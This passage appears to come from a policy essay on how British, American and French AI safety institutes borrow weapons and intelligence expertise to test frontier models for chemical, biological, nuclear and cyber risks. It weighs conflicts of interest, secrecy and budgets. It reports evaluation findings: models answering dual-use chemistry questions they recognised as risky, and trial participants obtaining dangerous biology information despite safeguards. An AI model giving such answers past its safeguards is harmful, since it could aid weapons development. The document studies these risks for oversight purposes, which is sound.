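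In its job notice for chemical and biological risks, the institute asked for a researcher who could judge whether AI models that design proteins might help someone make a weapon. Experience at Dstl or the defence ministry would count in an applicant's favour, but so would experience at a university, a biotech company or a public health body. Applicants did not need to have a security clearance already, but whoever got the job would have to pass Developed Vetting, a thorough background investigation that normally requires about ten years' residence in Britain. They would lose the job if the clearance lapsed.

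That last condition considerably reduces the pool of candidates, because many of the best people in AI are foreign. Davies, who heads the red team, is a 25-year-old American. The institute requires this level of vetting only for some jobs, so it can still hire people like him, but perhaps not for the work that most requires talking freely with weapons scientists.

### What Dstl has actually done

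Public accounts of Dstl's work on particular tests are hard to find. The 2025 announcement was a promise that the institute "will" partner with Dstl. In its later research agenda, the institute thanked its security partners in general for their insight into existing threats. Neither document makes clear whether scientists from Porton Down write questions, mark answers, lend laboratories or attend occasional meetings.

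Later official documents do not settle the question. In the *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a progress report from July, ministers list the institute's reports on AI and biology among their achievements and announce £580 million for Dstl's site at Porton Down, as part of a network of biosecurity centres. They do not connect the institute's work with the Porton Down funding.

The lack of public detail about Dstl's role has an innocent explanation. Dstl (2025) says that it routinely supplies specialist services to the Home Office and other departments, and that some sensitive work must stay inside government. UK AISI has said that it cannot publish its full methods, and its research agenda leaves out its dual-use science work. The public documents would probably look much the same whether Dstl's chemists were deeply involved in every chemical weapons test or Dstl had contributed almost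 nothing. Anyone who cites the partnership as proof that civilians can lead while defence scientists advise is therefore relying on an example whose details are unknown.

UK AISI does publish some of its results in this field. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, included a study of viral recovery (recreating a virus from scratch). According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, novices were almost five times more likely to write a workable laboratory plan for this with AI than with only the internet, and the institute tested the finding in a real laboratory. On 26 October 2026 it released two more studies, listed in its *Updates on AISI's work*. One found that removing dangerous material from the training data of protein models was an effective safeguard, though further training might undo it. The other tested whether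 AI coding agents could rebuild published biological tools from limited information. If they could, the case for restricting access to those tools would be weaker.

These publications show that a body with close ties to defence scientists can still report alarming results about biology. But the *New York Times* found that the institute shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies, so outsiders cannot tell how representative the published part is.

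The government is now repeating the arrangement in biosecurity. In October 2026 it announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) places the lab in a national initiative alongside Dstl and the human and animal health agencies, and promises it autonomy like UK AISI's. Its first tasks are to detect outbreaks and speed up vaccines, so it will not replace UK AISI in testing models.

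### The American taskforce

The United States made its clearest attempt to apply the middle view on 20 November 2024, when the US centre, then called the AI Safety Institute, announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the civilian institute would chair the taskforce, and the other members would contribute expertise, equipment and money. Together they would develop new tests, carry out joint risk assessments and red-team models. The subjects would include nuclear, chemical and biological security, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

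The taskforce's founding members included most of the agencies that hold the relevant secrets. The defence department brought the NSA and its own AI office, the Department of Homeland Security brought the federal cyber defence agency, and the National Institutes of Health joined for medicine and biology. The Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) lists the ten national laboratories that the department brought: the three nuclear weapons laboratories plus Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest and Savannah River.

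Not every laboratory on the taskforce sent weapons scientists. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory sent Jessica Baweja, a research psychologist, and Nathan Hodas, who led its investment in generative AI (PNNL, 2024). That may have been sensible, since a good test needs people who understand AI models and their users. But the list of famous laboratories gives little idea of how much classified knowledge the taskforce can draw on.

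The taskforce survived the change of president, and by May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies. NIST, which chairs it, can call a meeting and propose a test, but it cannot order the NSA to lend a hacking expert or Los Alamos to grade answers. If an agency decides that its experts are too busy, or prefers to run the test itself, NIST can do little except complain to the White House.

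The US centre can offer its partners access to AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements with it in 2024. In May 2026 the centre added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, and renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's policies. The agreements let government testers examine models before and after public release. NIST makes the centre the industry's main point of contact in government for this work. An AI company can therefore deal with one civilian office instead of approaching the weapons laboratories, the NSA and the homeland security department in turn.

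Events that same month showed that placing the centre in a civilian agency does not protect it from politics. Chris Fall had just become its director, and Axios notes that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, had reportedly lost the post after four days.

In the full version of the middle view, the civilian institute would run classified tests as well as unclassified ones, with its own cleared staff working in a borrowed secure building. The centre's present mission also falls short of this, because it gives the centre the lead only on unclassified tests. The mission statement lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of the risks to test for, but not nuclear weapons. Executive Order 14409 gave the main decision on classified cyber testing to the NSA's director, leaving the centre in a supporting role.

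### Money and staff

An institute with little money will have to borrow more experts, and the US centre has about an eighth as much to spend each year as UK AISI. The *New York Times* put the US centre's funding at roughly $10 million for 2026. The British science ministry gave UK AISI £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and planned £60 million for each of the following four years (DSIT 2025), which is about $80 million a year at the newspaper's exchange rate. The usual comparison makes the gap look forty-eightfold because it uses the newspaper's figure of £360 million (about $480 million) in government backing for UK AISI, which is presumably a total for several years.

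The gap will probably widen soon. In October 2026 the government promised UK AISI an extra £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That equals two years of its planned budget.

The money pays for more than 100 technical staff in Britain. If a specialist costs the US government $250,000 a year including overheads, the centre could employ 40 with $10 million, leaving nothing for computers, laboratories or trials with volunteers. Those 40 people would have to cover cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and assessments of Chinese models, so it is unsurprising that the taskforce's members agreed to lend equipment and money as well as advice.

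Even UK AISI is tiny beside its partners. Dstl has more than 5,000 people, and the investment at Porton Down alone is worth more than nine years of the institute's planned budget. But UK AISI needs only perhaps a dozen people who know enough about chemical and biological weapons to question what Dstl's experts tell them, and it can afford that many.

### The French alternative

France gave a security body a more senior role in INESIA, the national institute it set up in early 2025 to evaluate AI and keep it secure. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which coordinates security policy for the prime minister, steers INESIA together with a directorate of the economy ministry. INESIA has no legal existence of its own and links four existing organisations: the national cyber security agency, which is part of the secretariat; the computer science institute Inria; the national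 testing laboratory LNE; and PEReN, a government team that analyses digital platforms.

In France, civilian scientists can do much of the testing, but a security body helps direct their work. In Britain, the institute's civilian leaders set the direction and the security agencies advise them. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because the French secretariat is a coordinating office and not a spy agency. INESIA may well gain easier access to official secrets than UK AISI, but a foreign government asking who controls it would learn that a body with "defence" in its name helps direct it.

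### Senator Budd's letter

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, argued for a version of the middle view in a letter to the White House on 26 June 2026 (Senator Budd's office, 2026), after reports that officials had told the US centre to stop publishing its findings. He wrote to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and copied the director of the NSA.

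Budd accepted that the NSA's "world-class cybersecurity expertise" was critical for judging the dangers of leading models. He asked the administration to let the centre continue its work alongside the NSA and publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that the centre's staff had become a trusted resource for America's top AI developers and that their published findings helped other researchers build better tests. He also pointed out that the centre had warned American businesses away from unsafe products by reporting security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

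The last argument probably carried the most weight with the letter's readers. Budd wanted the centre to publish partly because its reports helped the United States compete with China, which has nothing to do with restraining security agencies. He also asked for less than the full middle view, because the centre would work with the NSA but would not control the tests or have the final word on the results. The letter is still evidence that a civilian tester has support among Republicans who admire the NSA.

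### Checking borrowed advice

Suppose a chemist from Dstl reads a model's answer about a nerve agent and tells UK AISI that the answer would not help an attacker, but that the reasons are secret. If nobody at the institute can assess those reasons, the institute is not really leading the test, and the government might as well save money by having Dstl run it directly.

Supporters of the middle view reply that the institute should hire people who can check the advice it receives. UK AISI's chemical and biological team already includes virologists, bacteriologists and biosecurity experts. Checking advice is also easier than producing it. A virologist who would never have thought of a particular obstacle can usually follow an explanation of why it matters, look for published experiments that contradict it, and ask a second specialist. Vetting is worthwhile here because cleared staff can hear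 the secret reasons for a conclusion as well as the conclusion itself.

I find no flaw in this reply for biology, and it seems nearly as good for chemistry and hacking.

The case is much weaker for nuclear weapons, where a checker would need access to Restricted Data and probably a career in a weapons laboratory. UK AISI's research agenda does not list nuclear weapons among its six areas of risk.

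The person best able to question Dstl's advice may be a former employee who learned the subject from the same colleagues and shares their assumptions. UK AISI can reduce this problem by mixing former defence scientists with people from universities and public health, as its job notice suggests it wants to do. The US centre has about an eighth of the money and can afford far fewer of either, so it will more often have to accept its partners' advice without checking it.

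## The case against close ties with defence and intelligence agencies

Critics worry that an institute may be unable to check a borrowed expert's advice, and also that the expert's employer has interests of its own. An intelligence service wants to break into foreign networks, a defence ministry wants to use AI, and both prefer to work in secret. The critics include a panel that advised President Obama, civil liberties advocates and the head of a think tank. They make four independent arguments, about conflicts of interest, neglected harms, secrecy and doubtful benefits.

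### An agency that both attacks and defends

The NSA breaks into other countries' computers and also protects American military networks. Both jobs involve finding flaws in software. If NSA staff find one in Windows, they can tell Microsoft, which will fix it for everybody, including the foreign officials the NSA spies on. Or they can keep it secret and use it, which leaves American hospitals exposed to anyone else who finds it.

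In 2013 a panel that President Obama had set up after Edward Snowden's leaks about NSA surveillance recommended separating the agency's defensive work from its spying. emptywheel's *NSA Reorganizing in Manner that Directly Conflicts with President's Review Group Recommendation* (2016) reproduces the panel's reasoning. The panel wrote that when the NSA's attackers find a way into a system, "they may be reluctant to have a patch that blocks their own access". It also noted that successful spying impresses senior managers more than successful defence, because spying produces intelligence they can see, while good defence means that nothing happens. The panel wanted the defensive arm, with about 3,000 people, to become a separate agency within the defence department. In 2016 the NSA instead moved to merge it with the spying arm, which had about eight times as many people.

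The same reasoning applies to AI models. The NSA's director now decides how good at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", while the agency's own staff use such models. Ferreira (2026), in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, relayed a report that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. It isn't clear which way this conflict of interest would bias the NSA's judgement. The agency would have a reason to call a powerful model dangerous if it wanted to delay everyone else's access and keep the model to itself, but a reason to call it safe if it feared that the developer would train out the hacking ability. No public evidence shows that the NSA has done either.

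Defenders of the NSA can point out that the government has for years managed this conflict over software flaws through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, created in 2010. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* explains how the process works. An agency that discovers a flaw unknown to the software's maker describes it to a secretariat and recommends disclosing it or keeping it secret. The other agencies on the review board, including the CIA and the departments of homeland security, energy and state, have five days to say how either choice would affect their work. If they cannot agree, they vote. The agency has seven business days to tell the maker about a flaw the board decides to disclose, and the board reviews any flaw it keeps secret again after a year.

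American officials say they disclose more than 90% of the flaws they review. The British government makes a similar claim, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation (2017), though GCHQ runs the British process itself. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* lists 39 American disclosures in fiscal year 2023, including ten reconsiderations from earlier years, but does not give the number of flaws that agencies kept. If 39 was 90% of the total, they kept about four. Zero Day cites a RAND study in which one set of flaws generally lasted seven years or more, so keeping four a year would produce a stock of about thirty.

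Thirty flaws is not many, but the agencies presumably keep the ones most useful for breaking into systems, which are also the ones the public would most like fixed. The estimate also leaves out flaws the government buys under a confidentiality agreement, because those don't go through the review.

A single software flaw can do enormous damage. The NSA used a hacking tool called EternalBlue against Microsoft's software for more than five years while some officials discussed whether to warn the company, according to the Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*. The tool leaked, and in May 2017 attackers used it to spread WannaCry, which locked computers around the world. Some technology executives privately told Fortune (2017) that the government was too willing to risk everyone's security for its own hacking. Officials replied that the United States was extremely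 careful, and the White House later defended keeping some flaws secret to use against very capable adversaries who might otherwise go undetected.

The process may have faults, but it gives the defenders a vote. Under the June 2026 order on AI models, by contrast, the NSA's director must consult other agencies but does not need their agreement.

A more fundamental reply is that separating attack from defence would make both worse. An article in Lawfare argued against the panel's proposal on the grounds that people who break into networks know how others will try it, and so should work closely with the people who protect networks. The panel agreed that they should work closely together but thought they could do so from separate agencies, so the two sides differ mainly over whether attackers and defenders should have the same boss.

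A recent case offers some support for the NSA. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the NSA and the US centre that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked the companies to pause the work, and in December the NSA issued a public warning, sooner than the companies had expected. The NSA might have been tempted to keep the progress secret because it reads foreign messages, and it probably lost some future intelligence by issuing a warning that foreign governments could also read. But the progress had already been kept secret for months, and outsiders cannot tell what the agency did with the information during that time.

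### What a focus on security leaves out

Defence scientists mostly study what enemies might do, so some critics fear that an institute close to the defence ministry will neglect the ways governments can harm their own citizens with AI.

The usual example is the renaming of the British institute in February 2025. When Rishi Sunak founded it as prime minister, he said it would explore all the risks of AI, including "social harms like bias and misinformation". The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports objections to the government's announcement that the institute would no longer work on bias. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, warned that a whole range of harms might go unaddressed, and pointed to scandals in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. Testing whether a model can explain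 nerve agents would not have prevented the best-known Dutch case, in which the tax authority used an algorithm that treated foreign nationality as a sign of possible fraud, and officials wrongly pursued thousands of families over childcare benefits.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, had a different worry about the same announcement. She took the partnership with Dstl to mean that the government was turning its attention to AI in its own defence and intelligence work. She welcomed the possibility that UK AISI would investigate the risks, but warned against "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" that would clear these systems before they were ready. On this view, close ties with the defence ministry could lead UK AISI to approve the systems the ministry buys instead of warning the public about them.

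The government responded to both objections. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that his department was addressing bias through other programmes, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge. He described the work with Dstl as assessing AI's "dual-use scientific capabilities", meaning skills useful for both research and weapons, and did not mention approving military systems. He also wrote that the country could not ignore risks that come from the models themselves rather than from people misusing them, so the institute's remit still extends beyond foreign enemies.

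Dividing the work this way is reasonable, since a virologist has no special insight into benefit fraud. But the Fairness Innovation Challenge supports people who develop remedies for bias, which is different from examining a company's unreleased model. Kyle's assurance to the UK Parliament that the institute's priorities had not changed is also hard to reconcile with Sunak's description. The narrowing in Britain seems real, but it is much less clear whether the defence ties caused it, because a minister made the decision and could have made the same one if Dstl did not exist.

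In the United States, the worry is about surveillance. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, criticises the June order for addressing hacking but not privacy and civil liberties, even though it gives the government early access to systems trained on enormous quantities of personal data. Defense One reports that the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, has said people will always check the agency's use of AI against surveillance law, but this is the agency's promise about its own conduct.

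A dispute between Anthropic and the defence department shows how relying on the department could become awkward for an institute. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), the department designated the company a "supply chain risk" in February 2026 after it refused to drop contract terms limiting the use of Claude for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found the designation unconstitutional. An institute that borrowed its experts from that department might well drop plans to publish a test of how well AI models can monitor a population.

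### A secret test that developers cannot contest

Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected to the executive order on the day Trump signed it. Developers don't have to hand over a model, but the NSA can still use its secret benchmark to label it "covered". "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label," Koopman wrote, as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. The government will share its assessments with developers "as appropriate", according to the Federal Register, so a company might not learn how its model scored.

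This matters only if the label has consequences. The order attaches few to it, but later events have strengthened Koopman's objection. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models. The Brennan Center notes that officials acted before the new classified testing could have begun, apparently on a tip from another company. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If this is right, the government is in practice running something close to a licensing system, and a developer whose model fails has no published standard to appeal to.

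Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, is concerned about everyone else who depends on the result. The order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. She argues that freedom of information requests will not work either. Security staff at a power company may have to decide whether to trust a model without knowing that the government has tested it. By contrast, when the government approves drugs or cars, it publishes at least some of its criteria and keeps records that courts and journalists can eventually examine. Hickok also expects few foreign governments to accept the NSA's word that an AI system is safe.

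She concedes that publishing the benchmark would help adversaries. But she argues that this doesn't justify denying a developer its score or any chance to dispute it, since an employee with a security clearance could dispute the score without revealing anything.

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, is more troubled by who will run the tests than by their secrecy. The Trump administration has cut the civilian cyber defence agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all of its senior career officials. In 2025 it also removed much of the NSA's leadership. The president's associates can also intervene. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days for testing, and the investor David Sacks reportedly helped delay the order until the period was cut to 30. Secrecy makes this worse, because outsiders could not tell whether a decision was made on technical grounds or as a favour.

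VandeHei responds that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skill and the people to do this work. That may be true today, but it is partly a result of the government's own choices, since the United States could afford a civilian institute as capable as Britain's.

### Whether weapons agencies add much

The security agencies' help may also fail to make anybody safer. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) argue that AI companies have adopted the vocabulary of safety engineering without its substance.

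In engineering, a safety claim concerns a particular use and a level of risk that society has agreed to accept. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of 100 deaths a year per million people. To earn the highest grade on one common scale, safety equipment must fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed. AI red-teamers have no comparable number. They try to get harmful answers, the developer adjusts the model, and nobody can say how much risk remains. Khlaaf and West fear that officials will nonetheless approve systems with only "a veneer of safety". They add that company secrecy and military classification make it very hard for independent experts to check those systems.

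Their main subject is AI that armed forces use, but the argument also applies to AI that could help people build weapons. When NNSA staff test a chatbot, their reputation makes it seem that the nuclear danger was serious and that the company has dealt with it, but the public has seen no results that establish either. Obtaining enriched uranium or plutonium is also probably the hardest part of making a nuclear weapon, and a chatbot cannot supply them.

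Meanwhile, the company gains sensitive knowledge, such as the risk indicators that NNSA agreed to share for Anthropic's classifier. In a statement on the British institute, Khlaaf warned that adversaries can extract sensitive training data from models. Someone who queried such a classifier often enough might also learn what the experts consider suspicious.

Anthropic explains the partnership by saying that nuclear information is so sensitive that a private company would struggle to assess the risk alone. Given how strict the law is, this is a good explanation of who should do the test, but it leaves open whether the risk is large enough to need one.

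Even a very small risk that AI models will help terrorists build a nuclear weapon might justify testing for it. Suppose that the models add one chance in a million each year that terrorists will build and use such a weapon, killing 100,000 people. That is an average of 0.1 deaths a year. American regulators typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so eliminating the risk would be worth over $1 million a year, enough to pay a few specialists. If the true chance is a thousand times lower, eliminating it would be worth only a little over $1,000 a year, and the tests are mostly for show. The National Nuclear Security Administration may have a good idea which estimate is closer to the truth, but it has not told the public.

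### Ending the ties or limiting them

None of these critics asks governments to cut every tie between AI testers and security agencies. The 2013 panel came closest to asking for a separation, but its plan would still have kept the NSA's defensive staff in the defence department, sharing what they knew with the agency's offensive staff. Hickok wants a robust public standard for evaluating AI and sees the US centre's existing work as the place to start. The Brennan Center wants Congress to set standards and points out that Congress could fund an independent testing authority. Koopman objects to a label that developers can neither see nor contest.

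Of the critics, Khlaaf seems the least intent on keeping the military out. She wants evaluation insulated from industry partnerships, and she and West want AI systems in defence to meet the military's long-established engineering standards. They think the armed forces have been too quick to abandon good practices for the methods of AI companies.

Someone who accepted all four arguments could go further and demand that institutes cut ties with these agencies completely. This would be feasible for hacking tests, since many skilled people work outside government. For nuclear weapons, it would probably mean giving up serious tests, because legal restrictions mean almost nobody else can assess the answers. Most of the critics' case is therefore compatible with a civilian institute that borrows experts, provided that it discloses the terms and keeps control of the final judgement.

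### The questions of fact

People who want the agencies to run the tests, people who want a civilian institute to borrow their experts and people who distrust the ties disagree partly about values, such as how much secrecy a democracy should tolerate. They also disagree about facts:

- How much of the expertise that weapons tests require can an institute find outside the security agencies?
- Do ties with those agencies change what a civilian body tests, concludes or publishes, as critics say happened when NIST relied on the NSA for cryptography?
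- Would a rival state believe a finding from an institute with these ties, and would it be any readier to believe one from an institute without them?
- Can an institute use the agencies' experts under rules that prevent them from controlling the result?

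## How much weapons expertise exists outside the security agencies

Experts outside the security agencies can judge most of what an AI model might contribute to a cyberattack or a biological weapon. They can judge less about chemical weapons and very little about nuclear weapon design.

### Nuclear weapons

The physics of a chain reaction can be found in any university library, but someone assessing a bomb design also has to know which dimensions and tolerances work. In the United States that knowledge is classified as Restricted Data, and nearly everyone who has it works or used to work for a weapons laboratory.

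People without weapons experience can get a long way using published sources. In 1964 the Livermore laboratory hired a few young physicists with no weapons experience and asked them to design a bomb from such sources. Within three years they had a design that the laboratory considered credible. But they needed Livermore's weapons scientists to confirm this, and a civilian assessing a bomb design produced by an AI model would need similar help.

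AI companies therefore use stand-in questions, which test knowledge close to the secret knowledge but have public answers. Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) explains that an attacker would need the kind of information covered by its multiple-choice questions on weapons, so a model that gets them wrong is less likely to be able to help cause severe harm. Correct answers show little about whether a model could help, because it may still lack other things the attacker needs.

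Tests of weapons knowledge are reassuring only when models fail them, and models have stopped failing. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, from February 2025, describes 222 general questions on nuclear engineering, which OpenAI had also used to test o1, and 87 harder ones on subjects such as enrichment technology, evading radiation detectors and improvised nuclear devices. An OpenAI research tool had already scored 77% on the general set and 74% on the harder one. Models have improved a great deal since, so these questions are presumably no longer reassuring. Jake Hecla, a nuclear security fellow at MIT, wrote all 309, so any gaps in his knowledge affect both sets.

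Testers can also study nuclear risk without including weapon design. For *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights asked 527 people with little training to plan attacks, with or without a model's help. In the nuclear scenario, participants played a black-market smuggler with $75,000 trying to obtain nuclear material and carry it across a border. Nobody had to design a weapon, and decades of work at nuclear reactors were enough to qualify an expert to mark the technical parts.

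The researchers found no material uplift in the nuclear scenario. They confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Amazon then retrained the model and tested it again before releasing it more widely. Privately recruited experts can evidently test for radiological risk well enough to prompt changes to a product.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026) reports that experts at workshops held by the Forum, an industry body for AI companies, found nuclear risks difficult to assess without highly classified information. The Forum suggests testing whether models would help people steal nuclear material or sabotage a plant, because an attacker's main obstacle is getting the material. That is probably true of terrorists, but it is less reassuring about a government that already has enriched uranium and lacks a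 working design. Details of how guards protect nuclear sites are also often secret, so the Forum's approach would still require some government help, though less.

### Chemical weapons

An assessor of chemical weapons has to know which ingredients are hard to get, what goes wrong when production grows from grams to kilograms, and how hard the product is to store and spread. Pesticide chemists, toxicologists and international weapons inspectors each know part of this, and much of the basic chemistry has been in print for decades. Failed attacks also provide evidence. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with trained chemists and its own plant, released impure sarin on crowded Tokyo trains in 1995 and killed about a dozen people, far fewer than it might have. But the Chemical Weapons Convention tightly limits who may make such agents, so most civilian experts have only read about them, while scientists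 at Porton Down have handled them.

DualChem, a 600-question test that Scale AI published with the US centre, shows what a test can do without classified questions. Experts wrote the questions, which cover subjects including molecular design and synthesis methods, and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked them. The questions are realistic and could have an innocent or a harmful purpose, such as how to synthesise a protein, whereas earlier chemistry tests concentrated on openly harmful requests. FedScoop reports that the models Scale tested generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best about 67%. Scale withholds the questions so that developers cannot train models on them.

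It is hard to say how dangerous the best model's score of 67% is. If a novice followed that model through ten steps and its mistakes were independent, all ten would be right only about 2% of the time. But some mistakes hardly matter, and a person who notices a failed step can repeat it. A weapons chemist would know which mistakes ruin a batch. DualChem also scores the models' own answers, so it doesn't measure how much better a person does with a model than without one.

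The benchmark's most useful result was that models often identified a question as dual-use and answered it anyway. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, had expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. University chemists can measure this as well as anyone at Porton Down, because it requires no secret knowledge.

Chemistry often shares a team or a contract with biology. Before it was renamed, the U.S. AI Safety Institute sought outside help with both in a contract notice titled *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities*. *It's time we took chem out of chem-bio*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues for assessing them separately and notes that many compounds of concern would not normally count as chemical weapons. A safety engineer at a chemical plant may know more about these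 compounds than a defence scientist does. *Mind the Chemical Gap* proposes another test that civilians could build, in which a model has to spot signs of chemical weapons work in fragments of public information such as customs records.

### Biological weapons

University researchers, vaccine companies and public health laboratories work with dangerous pathogens every day and publish much of what they learn. Governments still keep secrets about how to produce and spread pathogens as weapons, some from the American programme that ended in 1969. They also have intelligence about who is trying to make or use such weapons now.

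Outside experts have written tests that other experts find very hard. Expert virologists average only 22.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test, even with internet access, according to *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026). The Amazon model scored 29%. The research group Epoch AI, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, considers the test much more informative than older ones, which mostly ask for published facts rather than practical know-how. The experts' low average should also concern institutes, because virology has many specialities and a good virologist may be unable to mark an answer from another one.

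*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information about new models. Recent gains are concentrated in the difficult tasks that may matter most for real danger. As the easy questions become less useful, institutes will need rarer experts to write and mark the difficult ones.

Researchers outside government also ran the 153-person laboratory trial, the largest of its kind (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The participants, who had little laboratory experience, could use a well-equipped laboratory in Massachusetts for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Nobody told the participants how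 to do the work or which materials to choose.

The study's main measure was how many participants completed three tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Participants used a type of virus not known to cause disease. The staff who assessed the samples did not know who had used AI.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 68.8% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those with the internet alone. The researchers later pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have made success modestly less likely or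 more than twice as likely.

So few people completed all three tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of doing so. It also tested mid-2025 models, which are much weaker than today's. Its results are therefore poor evidence that a model released in December 2026 is safe, although the trial strongly suggests that civilians can run a demanding experiment of this kind.

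*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the participants may not have got everything they could out of the models. Almost 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting information with dangerous uses despite the safeguards.

Governments already draw on this outside expertise. The European Commission's AI Office, which has no weapons laboratories to call on, has turned to contractors for technical help with these risks. UK AISI has its own biologists but still needs the security agencies. In its summer job notice, it said its chemical and biological team would work more closely with the security services over the next twelve months than ever before, as well as with companies.

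### Cyberattacks

Security companies, universities and independent researchers find software flaws as part of their work, and they can often check a model's work by running it. If a model writes a program to break into a server, testers can try it on a copy of the server, which makes the program easier to check than a recipe for a nerve agent.

*CyberDualEval* (2026) is a recent example, built by academics and researchers from the security company depthfirst. Its 430 tasks are based on software flaws, and each has three phases: analysing the flaw, writing a demonstration that it exists, and writing a program that exploits it. For some tasks, the researchers built working environments in which a computer can check the answer. They also scored how much each response reduced an attacker's remaining effort, and found that current models do not distinguish well enough between low-risk and high-risk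 requests.

The security agencies know things these researchers do not, such as which flaws governments are keeping secret, how foreign hackers operate and which networks they are trying to enter. This gap matters more when the attacker is a state. Civilians have a good idea of what an unskilled criminal can do without AI, so they can judge what a model adds. To judge what it adds for Chinese or Russian intelligence, they would need good information about what those services can already do, which mostly only rival intelligence services have.

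Suppose a model finds a serious flaw in common software. A civilian tester would rightly call this dangerous and tell the software's maker. The NSA might also know that Russian hackers had been using the flaw for a year. If so, the model would give those hackers no uplift, but it could still help other attackers. The civilian's warning would be correct without this intelligence, though less complete.

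### Know-how that nobody has written down

Some of the knowledge needed to make a weapon isn't written down, even in secret documents. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a small pilot study, describes it as a kind of practical intelligence that people usually acquire through years of practice. If a lack of this knowledge stops most attackers, an institute needs someone who has done the work, and for nuclear weapons that person almost certainly learned it in a government laboratory.

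But security agencies can also lose their know-how. In the 2000s NNSA had great difficulty remaking Fogbank, the codename for a material used in an old warhead, because it had kept few records of the process and almost everyone who understood it had retired or left. A security clearance lets a scientist read an agency's records, but these may contain less knowledge than the agency's reputation suggests.

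OpenAI tried to test unwritten knowledge with multiple-choice questions about making biological weapons, which it wrote with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Some were meant to be answerable only by people who had tried the procedure themselves. GPT-4.5 scored 72%, below the 80% that experts reached by consensus but above the 63% that marked the 80th percentile of individual experts with PhDs. Either the model had learned a good deal of supposedly unwritten knowledge, or it could answer without it, perhaps by ruling out implausible options. The second explanation seems at least as likely, because the model learned mostly from text.

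Experts can also be wrong about which steps are hard. Hong and colleagues expected novices to struggle with growing cells, because people traditionally learn sterile technique from a mentor, but more than half of those with only the internet succeeded. A panel of specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete all three main tasks, about two and five times the actual rates. Participants in both groups said that YouTube had helped them most, so people may learn from videos much of what written instructions leave out.

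These errors concern ordinary laboratory biology, which thousands of people practise and publish on. A weapons scientist may be better at judging which steps amateurs would fail at, but very few amateurs have ever tried to make a weapon, so that judgement has been tested less. An institute that borrows such a scientist should ask whether the advice is based on observed failures or on guesswork.

### Whether former weapons scientists bring their loyalties

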